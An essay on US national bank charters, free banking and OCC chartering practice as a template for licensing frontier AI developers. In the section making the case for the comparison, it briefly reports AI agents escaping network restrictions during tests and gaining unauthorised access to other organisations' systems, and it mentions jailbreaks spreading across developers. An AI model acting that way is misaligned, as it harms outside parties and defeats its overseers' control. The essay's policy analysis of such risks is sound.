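# National bank chartering and prudential supervision as a template for licensing AGI developers

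## What a national bank charter is, and why it is proposed for AI developers

A national bank is a private, profit-seeking company created by a charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury. The charter makes the bank a legal entity and defines what business it may do, and the government can revoke it. A chartered bank is subject to prudential supervision, which is continuing oversight of its finances and management, meant to prevent its failure. In September 2025 the OCC supervised 961 national banks and federal savings associations (a related kind of bank that originally focused on home loans), according to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for fiscal year 2027. Together with 49 US offices of foreign banks, they held about $16.7 trillion in assets.

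Several people now want to apply parts of this system to the companies that build the most capable AI. Some of these companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal modelled her proposed AI charter partly on the national bank charter (*Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, 2026). Academic lawyers and at least one AI company's chief executive have also cited bank supervision as a precedent. Whether the precedent fits AI developers depends on what banks do and why governments supervise them so closely.

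### How a bank fails, and who pays

A bank borrows from depositors, who may ask for their money back at any time, and lends to households and companies that repay over years. A small bank might have $10 million in cash and $90 million in loans, and owe its depositors $90 million. The remaining $10 million is its capital, the part of its funding that belongs to the owners and absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors do. If borrowers default on $4 million, capital falls to $6 million and depositors lose nothing. If they default on $12 million, the bank is insolvent, because it has $88 million in assets and owes $90 million.

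A run usually damages a bank faster than bad loans do. Suppose depositors hear a rumour and withdraw $30 million. The bank hands over all its cash and must sell loans to raise the other $20 million. Buyers who know this will pay only 80 cents on the dollar, so the bank has to sell $25 million of loans. If depositors withdraw a further $20 million, it has to sell another $25 million of loans.

| $ million | Cash | Loans | Owed to depositors | Capital |
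|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| After $30 million of withdrawals | 0 | 65 | 60 | 5 |
| After $50 million of withdrawals | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The capital is gone even though no borrower has missed a payment, and any further withdrawal leaves less for the depositors still waiting. Anyone who thinks that others may run is therefore better off running first, which is how a bank that appears sound can close within days. The Swiss bank Credit Suisse collapsed over a weekend in 2023, after its supervisor had voiced concerns for years (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Say No?*).

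A bank's owners can lose no more than they put in, but they keep the whole profit when a risky loan pays off. Any further losses fall on depositors or their insurer, on businesses that cannot pay their staff, and on other banks, whose own loans lose value when a rival sells off similar ones in a hurry. Left alone, owners will tend to take more risk than the people exposed to these losses would accept. Public deposit insurance stops most runs because insured depositors no longer need to rush to withdraw their money. But it also gives them no reason to care how the bank lends, so supervisors have to monitor the lending instead.

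### The agencies

Three federal agencies and the states share the work of chartering and supervising banks, an arrangement that is more a product of history than of design. Scott (2022) describes their roles in *An Analysis of Bank Charters and Selected Policy Issues*, a report for Congress. A bank's founders can apply for a charter from the OCC or a state banking agency. If the OCC grants the charter, it is also the bank's main supervisor, and the bank must join the Federal Reserve System, the US central bank. If a state grants the charter, the state supervises the bank with the Federal Reserve if the bank chooses to join, or with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it doesn't. The Federal Reserve also supervises the parent companies that own banks, and lends to banks that run short of cash. The FDIC insures deposits at both national and state banks. When an insured bank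 fails, the FDIC acts as receiver, taking over the bank and selling it or winding it up.

National banks are a minority of US banks but hold most of the assets. By Scott's figures, the OCC oversaw 1,019 of the country's 4,914 insured banks and savings institutions in September 2021, and these held about 65% of the assets.

The OCC gets about 94% of its money from fees it levies on banks and none from Congress's annual appropriations. Of its 3,482 full-time posts in fiscal 2025, 61 were for chartering and 3,090 for supervision, according to the agency's figures. Proposing a charter for AI developers therefore mostly means proposing a large, permanent inspectorate.

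### Charter, licence and incorporation

Most American companies begin when somebody files papers with a state. The state does not assess whether the business is a good idea, and the new company may do anything lawful. To enter a regulated trade, it also needs a licence, which permits an existing company to do something the law otherwise forbids. Stock exchanges and securities dealers, for example, are formed under state law but need federal permission to operate.

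A national bank charter both creates a company and permits it to do banking business, and the company may do only that business and what goes with it. A firm that loses a licence still exists and can try something else, but a bank's legal existence depends on its charter. According to the OCC's description of its work, printed in a report from the Treasury's inspector general (Treasury OIG, 2026), it charters national banks but licenses the US offices of foreign banks. The OCC doesn't need to create those foreign banks because they already exist under the law of their home countries.

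No other federal agency routinely creates profit-making companies in this way. AI developers, like nearly all American businesses, incorporate under state law. A federal "AI charter" could therefore mean either a new kind of federal corporation or just a licence called a charter.

### What the bank gets and what it accepts

A charter is an exchange, and Scott lists what the bank receives: the right to take deposits from the public and lend them out, deposit insurance, access to the Federal Reserve's payment systems, and emergency loans from the Federal Reserve. Deposit insurance is very valuable because depositors who cannot lose their money will accept a low interest rate. A national bank can also charge customers across the country the interest rates that its home state allows, even where the customer's own state sets a lower ceiling. A payday lender without a charter has to obey the lending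 rules of every state it works in.

In return, the bank lets supervisors examine its books, systems, staff and decisions. It must hold a minimum amount of capital. Its examiners can object to a practice as a threat to "safety and soundness", a legal standard that lets them step in even when the bank has broken no specific rule. Its parent company generally has to stay out of non-financial business. The government closes the bank if its condition becomes bad enough.

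The government gets banks to accept supervision in two ways. It forbids anyone to take deposits without authorization, and it offers banks that accept its terms benefits they badly want. The benefits matter because founders who dislike the OCC's terms can go to a state agency instead, and some do choose a charter for its regulator. Few would apply for a national charter if it brought only burdens.

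### Outsourcing or licensing

The OCC now treats a national bank charter much as Scott describes it, as "effectively a business license", but Congress first used these charters to give private firms a job it regarded as the state's own. When it began chartering national banks during the Civil War, it wanted them to issue a sound and uniform paper currency. The Treasury was already printing its own notes, the greenbacks, and several members of Congress asked why it should not just print more. Salmon Chase, the Treasury secretary, replied that a government short of money would be tempted to print too much. He also feared the consequences if the Treasury began lending notes itself and so became a government bank. Private shareholders would limit both dangers. Congress therefore had private banks issue the currency, and took a share of the proceeds through a duty on their notes and deposits.

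On this account, the government uses charters to outsource the creation of money, so a national bank is more like a public contractor than a business that needs permission to operate. National banks no longer issue their own banknotes, but they still create money by lending. When a bank lends $1,000 by crediting the borrower's account, it adds $1,000 to what the public can spend.

The two readings lead to different decisions. A government that issues licences admits everyone who meets the standard, whereas one that hires contractors takes only as many as it needs and may turn away qualified applicants. It also has good reason to interpret any unclear powers of its contractors narrowly. For most of its history the OCC acted like a government hiring contractors, and asked whether a town needed another bank. In 1980 it announced that it would rarely refuse a charter because of market conditions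 alone. It has since claimed the power to charter firms that lend money or pay cheques but take no deposits, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that national banks exist to supply money.

The outsourcing account does not apply easily to AI, because the US government has never treated training AI models as its own function and so has nothing to delegate. Perhaps sufficiently powerful AI ought to count as a public function, as armies do, but that claim needs a defence that the banking precedent does not provide. The licensing account applies more easily, but if a bank charter is only a demanding licence, then aviation, medicines or nuclear power might serve equally well as models. Banking would still have the advantage that its supervisors oversee whole companies, including their management and finances, whereas a drug regulator mostly approves products.

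### The case for the comparison

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The boundary of the category is less clear. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill of June 2026, would place its duties on developers that have trained the most powerful models and take in more than $500 million a year. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, suggests a threshold based on the computing power used in training. A revenue test will miss a capable laboratory with nothing yet to sell, and a computing test will miss capable developers as training becomes more efficient. Banks are easier to identify because a firm either takes deposits or does not.

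Wills makes the fullest general argument for supervising these companies as governments supervise banks. He describes supervision as a power to gather information combined with discretion to act on it. Parliament or Congress would bar any company that did not submit to supervision from certain activities, such as training a model above the threshold. Supervisors would then read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff. At first they might only pass good safety practice from one company to another. Later they could delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. The approach suits fields in which private firms know more than the government and the technology changes faster than anyone can write rules for it. It also lets the government learn about risks that are still speculative without first committing to rigid rules.

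AI companies acknowledge the gap in information between them and outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has instead given employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In the first results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take a good deal on trust. The same is true in banking, where examiners keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, but those examiners report to an agency that can act on information the public never sees.

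The other half of the argument is that AI developers can harm outsiders, as some already have. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The victims had no say in how the tests were set up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. If he is right, supervising those choices could affect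 how large the risks are.

Problems may also spread between AI companies, as they do between banks. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, gives the example of a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) that works on one developer's system and then on similar systems elsewhere before any of the companies has finished its own review. No single company is well placed to anticipate this.

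### Objections, and where the comparison breaks

Wills acknowledges that his proposal has drawbacks. Supervisors can grow too deferential to an industry that pays far better than their agency does. Discretion can turn arbitrary and leave companies unsure what the law requires of them. An agency that holds the secrets of every frontier developer is also an obvious target for hackers. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead on AI, made a cruder version of the complaint when he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with queues. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true, but banking is a mixed example because, according to Scott, regulators and legislators have worried for years about how few new banks apply to open.

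Other critics think the banking comparison makes what AI companies have agreed to so far sound stricter than it is. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that announced the plan for outside evaluators, cites supervisors embedded in banks as a precedent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage and argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. This is a strong objection to calling the present arrangement supervision, but if anything it is a reason to build real supervision.

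The deeper difficulties come from the differences between banks and AI developers. An AI developer has no depositors. Its money comes from investors, lenders and customers, who know they may lose it, so it cannot suffer a run as described in the table above. Its bankruptcy would still cause losses. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone had entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion by August 2026. But those losses would fall first on commercial partners who chose to deal with the developer. The harm that worries proponents of an AI charter is different, because a developer could cause it while making record profits. Bank supervisors guard against the failure of the firm, and many of their tools, especially capital requirements, are designed for that purpose.

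No public fund backs AI developers as the FDIC backs banks. Governments often justify bank supervision by saying that the public insures the deposits and may therefore inspect the books, an argument that does not apply to AI companies. But without an insurer, the victims of an accident bear whatever losses the company cannot or will not pay, which makes prevention more valuable.

Finally, nobody has yet offered AI developers much in return for accepting a charter. Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's proposal would leave state laws in force, so a chartered company would gain little beyond access to the market. The closest proposal to a bank's privileges is the Great American AI Act, which would override state regulation for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI but not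 how companies build it. However, the Act would shield the whole industry at once, whereas a national bank's relief from state law comes with its own charter and can be lost with it. The bill was also only a draft, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that Congress had moved little AI legislation towards enactment. If a charter carried no worthwhile privilege, developers would seek one only because operating without it was prohibited, and they would have strong reason to fight the requirement or move abroad.

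None of this settles the matter for bank regulation as a whole, because a government could copy some parts without the others. It could copy only the rules on who may open a bank. It could copy examination without capital requirements, or adapt capital requirements if someone can measure the risks they are supposed to cover. Any of these parts would need enforcement, up to and including the power to close a firm.

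## Free banking and the National Bank Act as two ways of licensing

Before the Civil War, the states chartered nearly all American banks. At first, founders needed a special act of their state legislature, and had to convince legislators that the town needed another bank and that they could run it competently. From 1837 some states replaced this judgement with published terms and admitted anyone who met them. Americans called this free banking because entry was open, but every bank still had to lodge security with the state before it could issue money. In 1863 and 1864 Congress adopted much of the same design for national banks and added federal inspectors. A government could use either system to license AI developers. It could admit any company that posts security against the harm it might cause, or admit companies on set terms and keep inspecting them.

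### How free banking worked

Michigan passed the first free banking law in 1837, and New York and Georgia followed in 1838. *New Evidence on the Free Banking Era* (Rolnick and Weber 1983) lists eighteen states with such a law by 1860, although seven of them saw very little free banking.

Banks of the time issued their own paper money. A banknote was a promise to pay the holder in gold or silver coin on demand, and a bank profited by issuing notes worth more than the coin it held. Under a free banking law, the founders raised a minimum amount of capital, bought government bonds of a type listed in the law, and deposited them with a state official. They could then issue notes up to the bonds' official value. The bank collected the interest on its bonds as long as it redeemed its notes. If it refused coin to even one noteholder, the state closed it, sold the bonds and divided the proceeds among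 the noteholders. Most states also gave noteholders first claim on the bank's other assets, but depositors had no such protection.

The safety of bond-backed notes depended on the price of the bonds. Suppose two banks each have $10,000 of capital. The first issues $100,000 of notes, fully backed by bonds, and keeps $10,000 in coin. The second issues $50,000 of notes, also backed by bonds, takes $40,000 in deposits, and puts $50,000 into coin and loans. If bond prices then fall by 20%, the first bank loses $20,000 and can no longer cover its notes in full. The second loses $10,000, which wipes out its capital but leaves enough assets to cover its notes and deposits.

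| $ | Bank holding mostly bonds | Bank that also lends |
|---|---|---|
| Owed to noteholders | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Owed to depositors | 0 | 40,000 |
| Coin and loans | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Bonds before the fall | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Bonds after the fall | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| All assets after the fall | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Noteholders receive, per dollar | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The first bank's noteholders lose 10 cents on the dollar, even if its owners were honest and deposited full security on the day they opened. The second bank has lost all its capital but can still pay everyone, provided its loans sell for their full value. A fall in bond prices also tends to hit many banks at once, because the law made them all choose from the same short list of bonds. As the state closes these banks and sells their bonds, prices may fall further.

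### How often free banks failed

Historians long described free banking as a fiasco. In the usual story, "wildcat" bankers opened offices in remote places, spent their notes in distant towns, and vanished before anyone could redeem them for coin. Rolnick and Weber tested this story against state auditors' reports from four states, chosen to include some with good reputations and some with bad. They counted a bank as failed only if it closed and paid less than face value for its notes. Their failure percentages leave out 31 banks whose final payments they could not trace.

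| State and period | Free banks | Closed | Failed | Estimated noteholder losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1838–63 | 449 | 160 (36%) | 34 (8%) | $597,000 |
| Wisconsin, 1852–63 | 140 | 79 (56%) | 37 (26%) | $503,000 |
| Indiana, 1852–63 | 104 | 89 (86%) | 24 (31%) | $374,000 |
| Minnesota, 1858–62 | 16 | 11 (69%) | 9 (56%) | $165,000 |
| Total | 709 | 339 (48%) | 104 (15%) | $1.6 million |

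About half the free banks closed, but fewer than a third of those are known to have paid noteholders less than face value. Holders of a failed bank's notes lost about 26 cents on the dollar in New York and 71 cents in Minnesota. Most free banks were not fly-by-night operations. Free banks lasted 7.9 years on average in New York and 4.3 in Wisconsin, though half of Indiana's closed within about a year.

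*The Free Banking Era* (Rockoff, 1974) estimates that noteholders in all the free banking states lost a total of about $1.9 million up to 1860. Rockoff calculated that a 2% rise in prices would probably have cost them more than that in a single year.

Jaremski's *Free Bank Failures* (2010) reports a worse record than Rolnick and Weber do, with almost 30% of 872 free banks unable to pay their noteholders in full. Rolnick and Weber's choice of states is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because if Jaremski's total includes their 709 banks and 104 failures, nearly all of the other 163 banks must have failed. The two studies probably classify some of the same banks differently.

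### Wildcats and falling bond prices

Where wildcat banks appeared, the state had usually overvalued the bonds backing their notes. As Rockoff explains, if a state lets a banker issue $100 of notes against bonds that cost $90, the banker can spend the notes, abandon the bank and keep $10. If the bonds cost $110, he would lose $10 by doing this.

Michigan's first free banking law accepted mortgages on land at face value. A founder could mortgage a worthless plot, get friends to certify that it was valuable, and receive notes against it. During a financial crisis, the state had also suspended banks' duty to redeem their notes in coin. The legislature suspended the free banking law in April 1838. Even in Michigan the losses are uncertain. Rockoff put them at $1 million, more than half of his national total, but he probably counted the notes at face value, although many people had accepted them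 only at a discount. Rolnick and Weber found an 1839 report in which the state's bank commissioners were confident that all but two of the 20-odd free banks then in liquidation could pay their noteholders.

Minnesota accepted certain railroad bonds at 95% of face value when they were almost worthless on the market. The official in charge could have marked them down but was reluctant to, because the state had issued the bonds and might appear to be repudiating its own debt. Massachusetts erred in the other direction, valuing bonds so strictly that no bank opened under its 1851 law until 1859.

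Fraud explains much less of what happened elsewhere. Rolnick and Weber (1982), in *A New Explanation for Free Bank Failures*, found that most failures came when bond prices were falling. All of Wisconsin's came in 1860 and 1861, as the approach of war cut the value of Southern states' bonds. Falling prices do not explain everything, since many banks survived them. According to *Bank failures in banking panics*, the riskiness of a bank's holdings before a panic helps predict whether it failed and how much its noteholders lost. Jaremski tested both explanations together and concluded that backing notes with bonds was the underlying problem, but that a bank could protect itself by making more loans and issuing fewer notes, as the second bank did in the example above.

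Noteholders' losses also depended on who owned the bank. Chicago's private bankers generally closed their free banks without loss to noteholders, as Economopoulos found in *Illinois Free Banks*, while losses at other closed banks depended on which bonds the banks held. A law based only on the bonds did not account for this difference between owners.

It is also unclear how much the public gained from open entry. Jaremski and Rousseau's *Banks, free banks, and U.S. economic growth* finds that free banks had little or no effect on growth, although banks with traditional state charters seem to have promoted manufacturing and the growth of towns.

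### The National Bank Acts

Congress wanted both a uniform currency and buyers for its Civil War bonds. Liberty Street Economics' *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (2019) explains that requiring banks to back their notes with federal debt would provide both. The National Currency Act of 1863 and the National Bank Act of 1864 therefore kept the basic terms of free banking but made them stricter.

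Founders first had to raise at least $50,000 in capital in a town of up to 6,000 people, $100,000 in one of up to 50,000, and $200,000 in a larger city. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) treats this rule as a barrier to entry. The rule set a fixed sum for opening a bank, whereas a modern capital requirement rises as the bank grows.

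The bank then deposited Treasury bonds with the government and received notes worth up to 90% of the bonds' value. To issue $100,000 of notes, it needed about $111,000 of bonds, so the bonds could lose 10% of their value and still cover the notes. If the bank failed, the Treasury redeemed its notes in full and recovered what it could from the bonds and the bank's other assets.

Shareholders had extra liability. Someone with $1,000 of shares in a failed bank could lose the $1,000 and then have to pay up to another $1,000 out of personal property. This gave shareholders a reason to monitor the managers.

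The most important addition was inspection. The Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, could send examiners into any national bank to go through its books and question its officers under oath. Banks also filed regular balance sheets, which the OCC published. Free banking had relied heavily on noteholders to discover trouble, and Rockoff points out that each had good reason to leave the job to others. Anyone who travelled to a distant bank to demand coin bore the whole cost, but every noteholder shared in the proceeds when the state sold the bonds.

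Existing state banks were slow to convert, so in 1865 Congress imposed a 10% tax on state banknotes, due when a bank paid them out. A bank that could earn 6% a year by lending its notes would now lose money by issuing them. Congress left state banks legal but made an important part of their business unprofitable and offered a national charter as the alternative. By 1871 about 1,700 national banks were open, according to Carlson and colleagues.

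### When the government began to choose

Rockoff calls the new law "a sort of national free banking act", and for several decades the description was fair. Congress capped the total volume of national banknotes until 1875, which gave early Comptrollers a reason to ration charters. The law also let them turn away founders they suspected of having a purpose other than banking. Otherwise, a group that met the terms could generally expect a charter. In Carlson and colleagues' data, every national bank founded between 1871 and 1899 met its capital minimum, and about two-thirds opened with exactly that amount, so raising the money was evidently the main hurdle.

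Comptrollers did not always like this, and in 1876 John Jay Knox argued that small new banks in large cities weakened the ones already there. But officials gained a firm legal basis for such judgements only with deposit insurance. Congress created the FDIC in 1933, and the Banking Act of 1935 required officials to weigh a new bank's capital, earnings prospects, management and usefulness to the community before it could be insured. Once a public fund had to pay when a bank failed, the government had a direct interest in who ran the bank. Zaring, in *The Bank Charter and Its Would-Be Modernizers*, calls the modern version a "fit and proper" test of the founders.

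### What higher barriers to entry did

The old capital minimums created a natural experiment. When a census showed that a town had passed 6,000 people, the capital needed to open a national bank there doubled from $50,000 to $100,000. Carlson and colleagues compared towns just above the line with similar towns just below it after the censuses of 1870, 1880 and 1890. Their data covered about 1,700 towns, nearly all with only one or two national banks. Banks already in a town kept their old requirement, so any difference in how they behaved should reflect the weaker threat from new rivals in towns above the line.

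Higher barriers to entry made banks safer but reduced lending growth. According to published estimates summarized in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"* (Calef, Chzhen and colleagues, 2023), towns above the population threshold gained 0.21 to 0.27 fewer national banks over the next decade. Lending by existing banks in those towns grew by 12 to 15 percentage points less, compared with average growth of about 27%, and their failure rate was about 8 percentage points lower. Carlson and colleagues also found that these banks funded more of their assets with owners' money, and that farm output per person was lower in the surrounding counties. Lending slowed soon after the census, even in towns where the number of banks stayed the same. Banks below the threshold had apparently been lending freely in part to keep rivals out.

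Calef and colleagues reproduced almost all of the analysis. When they dropped the most extreme observations, several results lost statistical significance. Some results also changed when they controlled for earlier values, although doing so sometimes made the sample much smaller. The estimate for failures also looks large compared with the average failure rate of about 4%. The direction of these effects is more believable than their size.

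### How state banks recovered

The note tax became less effective as Americans switched from banknotes to cheques. A state bank that took deposits and paid cheques had no notes to tax, and its state often required less capital than Congress did. Some states let an official decide whether to admit new banks, as Carlson and colleagues note, but others passed their own free banking laws. *Essays on Finance and Real Activity during the U.S. National Banking Period* finds that the resulting spread of state banks weakened local monopolies in the countryside and helped farm output grow.

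In 1900 Congress cut the minimum capital for a national bank to $25,000 in towns with fewer than 3,000 people. Founders could now choose between state and national charters, and an authority that asked for more than its rival risked losing banks to it. The number of American banks rose from 4,338 in 1886 to 30,812 in 1921, an increase that the Mercatus Center's *Bank Instability Concerns Asset Risk and Leverage Rather Than Size* attributes largely to falling capital requirements. After the panics of the 1920s and early 1930s, only 14,146 remained. The panics had many causes, but thinly capitalized banks were less able to survive them. State and national authorities still compete for banks, and the OCC has a financial reason not to drive banks away because it depends on their fees.

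### Posted security or continuing inspection for AI developers

A government that copied free banking would let any company train frontier models once it had posted security against the harm they might do. A start-up would face the same published terms as Google. No official would have to judge whether a company's safety plans were good, which is attractive because experts disagree about what a good plan looks like.

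The security would have to match the possible loss, however. A banknote had its value printed on it, so a state knew exactly what a bank owed its noteholders and only had to value the bonds. The loss from an AI accident has no figure fixed in advance. The security must also keep its value in the event it is meant to cover. Free banks often failed together because they had deposited the same few kinds of bond. Shares in AI companies would have a similar weakness, since a serious accident at one developer could cut the price of them all. Whoever values the security must also be free to reject it. A government keen to see its own AI companies succeed might hesitate to do so, just as Minnesota's official did.

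Free banking also had a clear trigger, because a noteholder who asked for coin and did not get it knew at once that the bank had defaulted. People harmed by an AI system may not know which model was responsible, or even that one was. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's own engineers took about two months to understand what they had seen. Posted security might work for frequent, moderate and traceable harms, such as fraud losses or damage to another company's computers. It offers little protection against a disaster that kills many people, because no payment can reverse it.

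Inspection can in principle catch a danger before anyone is hurt, and it doesn't require the government to put a price on the danger first. It does require examiners who can recognize the danger and have the authority to act on what they find. It also requires developers to join the licensing system and stay in it. The note tax brought banks into the national system, but it applied only to notes, so Congress lost much of its hold when customers moved to deposits. A licence requirement triggered by the size of a training run could also lose its hold as training becomes more efficient. Rival authorities could weaken the system too, by offering softer frontier licences. Congress could prevent American states from doing this, but not other countries.

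The National Bank Act combined the two approaches, security and inspection. Bonds and the Treasury's promise to redeem their notes protected noteholders, while examiners watched the rest of each bank's business. An AI licensing regime could likewise require developers to post security for losses that can be estimated, and have inspectors concentrate on those too uncertain to estimate.

Either kind of licence would make it harder for new developers to enter. The threshold study gives some reason to think this could make existing developers more careful, since banks that faced less threat from new rivals took fewer risks. But those banks were trying to avoid their own failure, which is not the main worry about AI developers. A frontier developer would also still be racing its large rivals, which the barrier would not keep out.

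## How a new national bank is approved, and what an AI entry licence would test

Founders in the 1870s could generally open a national bank once they had raised the minimum capital. Today, founders must also persuade the OCC that they can run a bank safely and profitably. Few of the questions the OCC asks have a numerical answer. Officials licensing AI developers would face similar questions with far less experience.

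### From first meeting to opening day

The OCC's chartering rule, 12 CFR 5.20 (*Organizing a national bank or Federal savings association* in the eCFR), calls for a new national bank to have at least five organisers, who normally meet agency staff before they file. Every organiser, director, executive officer and holder of 10% or more of the shares must submit fingerprints and a report on their career and finances. Organisers need not be rich, but the OCC expects directors to buy enough shares to show commitment. The proposed bank may not pay anyone a fee that depends on the OCC's decision.

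The most important document is the business plan. It describes the market, the managers and the risks, and projects the bank's balance sheet and income. OCC staff check whether its assumptions are reasonable. If the organisers expect to lose 0.5% of their loans a year to default, staff can compare that figure with the loss rates of banks that already make such loans. The OCC weighs the plan and the organisers together, and expects more of both where competition is intense. Experienced executives can make up for a board that is new to banking, but the OCC can reject an application for unrealistic earnings forecasts alone.

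The OCC then approves the application, approves it with conditions, or denies it. It can also return an incomplete application without a decision. In its bulletin *Filing Decision Process* (June 2026), the OCC warned that founders must define every product "with particularity", including how they will run it and control its risks. A lawyer quoted in *Applicants Race To Secure National Bank Charters* (Stewart, 2026) summed up the message as "Don't give us your slop". He and another adviser suspected that some applicants had used AI to write their applications.

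A successful group first receives preliminary approval, which lets it organise the bank but not open it. It must raise its capital within 12 months and open within 18, or the approval normally expires and investors get their money back. The usual conditions, listed in *Skinny Charters* (Zaring, 2025), require the bank to appoint a full-time compliance officer and an outside auditor, and any parent company to agree to supply cash and capital if the bank runs short.

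Our lender also wants to take insured deposits, so it needs a separate decision from the FDIC. In an old template for approval letters, the OCC assumes that the bank will obtain this insurance and reserves the right to withdraw approval at any time before the bank opens. A charter without insurance can be useless to a company that wants ordinary depositors. Walmart sought a Utah bank charter in the 2000s but could not get FDIC insurance, and it withdrew its application in 2007.

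Before the bank opens, OCC examiners visit to check that it has met the agency's conditions, according to National Law Review's account of charters for financial technology firms. The OCC then gives final approval and issues the charter. For at least two more years, the OCC can veto any new director or officer, and the bank must usually consult it before departing significantly from its business plan.

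Zaring found that national banks approved between 2018 and 2020 waited an average of 189 days for conditional approval. A lawyer interviewed by Stewart said conditional approval usually takes six to eight months, and final approval about another year. Established banking groups in good standing have a faster route and can receive preliminary approval for a new bank as soon as 45 days after filing.

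### Numbers, judgement and precedent

A clerk could check some requirements, such as the five organisers, the fingerprints and the deadlines, but these seldom decide the outcome. The important tests are whether management is competent, whether the bank can reasonably expect to make a profit, and whether its capital is sufficient for the business it plans. The OCC must even judge how much capital a bank needs to open, because the rule doesn't set a fixed sum as Congress did in 1864. According to Zaring, the OCC usually asks for a few million dollars.

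Two refusals in the summer of 2026 give some idea of how the OCC uses this discretion. In July it turned down Wise, a British payments company that wanted to open a national trust bank. Less than a month after Wise applied, several states had imposed a public order and a $4.2 million penalty on its US subsidiary over alleged weaknesses in its controls against money laundering (Orrick, *OCC denies national trust bank charter application over alleged BSA/AML deficiencies*, 2026). Banking Dive reported that the OCC also found the proposed managers had too little experience of fiduciary business, which means managing property on other people's behalf. In August the agency refused Bunq, a Dutch online bank.

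The chartering rule does not specify how much an order like the one against Wise should count. Refusal letters help later applicants work this out, and the OCC promised in June to publish all of them. Approval letters help much less. SEON's *The OCC Only Explains Itself When It Says No* gives the example of Mercury, a financial technology company whose April letter mentioned "certain regulatory and policy requirements" without listing them.

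To see how consistent the approval letters were, Zaring took the ten most recent letters for national banks and the ten most recent for national trust banks, and used plagiarism software to find matching phrases of at least five words. The median overlap was 25% for whole letters. For trust banks, it was 57% in the sections that set conditions and 78% in the conclusions. Letters to two crypto companies, Anchorage and Protego, had identical conclusions. The least typical letters went to two businesses converting to a national charter, the large Ohio bank Fifth Third and the online lender LendingClub.

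Zaring concludes that the OCC follows its own precedents, much as a court does. His evidence is suggestive but weak, because officials who start from the same template will produce similar letters however they reach their decisions. He also compared only approvals, and a test of whether the OCC treats similar applicants alike would have to include applicants it refused or discouraged. An AI licensing agency would have no precedents at first, and its early decisions about a handful of very large companies could become the pattern for everyone else.

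### How crypto companies moved the boundary

The OCC also has some discretion over what counts as a national bank. A trust bank manages or safeguards other people's property, and most national trust banks have no insured deposits. In 1978 Congress confirmed that the OCC could charter a national bank and limit it to the operations "of a trust company and activities related thereto". Crypto companies now rely on that phrase to seek federal charters so that they can hold digital assets for customers (custody). A trust bank that takes no deposits does not need the FDIC's agreement, and its federal charter can replace a collection of state licences.

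In December 2025 the OCC conditionally approved five trust banks tied to digital assets, among them Ripple and Paxos, according to Future Nexus. In February 2026 it approved three more, including one for the payments company Stripe, as ICBA (2026), the trade association for community banks, reported with disapproval. Stewart counted a dozen further applications for national charters from crypto and other digital-asset businesses between early January and mid-June. Simpson Thacher (2026), a law firm, called the overall pace of chartering unmatched in recent history. The approvals come with limits. For one of the February banks, the OCC set capital and liquidity minimums and restricted the bank's activities, according to Orrick's *OCC conditionally approves national trust charter for digital assets-focused bank* (2026).

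The OCC's rule was awkward for these applicants because since 2003 it had described trust banks' business as "fiduciary activities", and the agency generally regards custody as non-fiduciary. In January 2026, *National Bank Chartering* proposed replacing those words with the phrase Congress used in 1978. The OCC adopted the change as proposed, effective from 1 April.

Several commenters argued that a trust company's operations are fiduciary by definition, citing a 1979 appeals court decision. In its final rule, *National Bank Chartering* (2026), the OCC replied that the court had not needed to settle the point, and that Congress had used the word "fiduciary" elsewhere in banking law and could have used it here. The OCC added that national trust banks already held nearly $2 trillion in custody accounts, and that the new wording neither expanded nor reduced its powers.

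This is a good argument that a trust bank may do more than fiduciary business, but it doesn't settle whether a trust bank may do almost no fiduciary business. The OCC declined to say how much would be enough and will decide case by case.

State regulators also protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Crypto-Backed Rule Expanding Trust Bank Services Finalized* (2026). They have an interest in opposing federal charters, since a company that holds one can escape much of their supervision. They sued over an earlier OCC plan to charter financial technology firms before any firm had applied. The legal scholars Lev Menand and Morgan Ricks objected to that plan because it could open federal charters to an enormous range of businesses. Zaring argues instead that companies outside banking already do much of what banks used to do, so the government should offer them limited "skinny" charters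 and supervise them.

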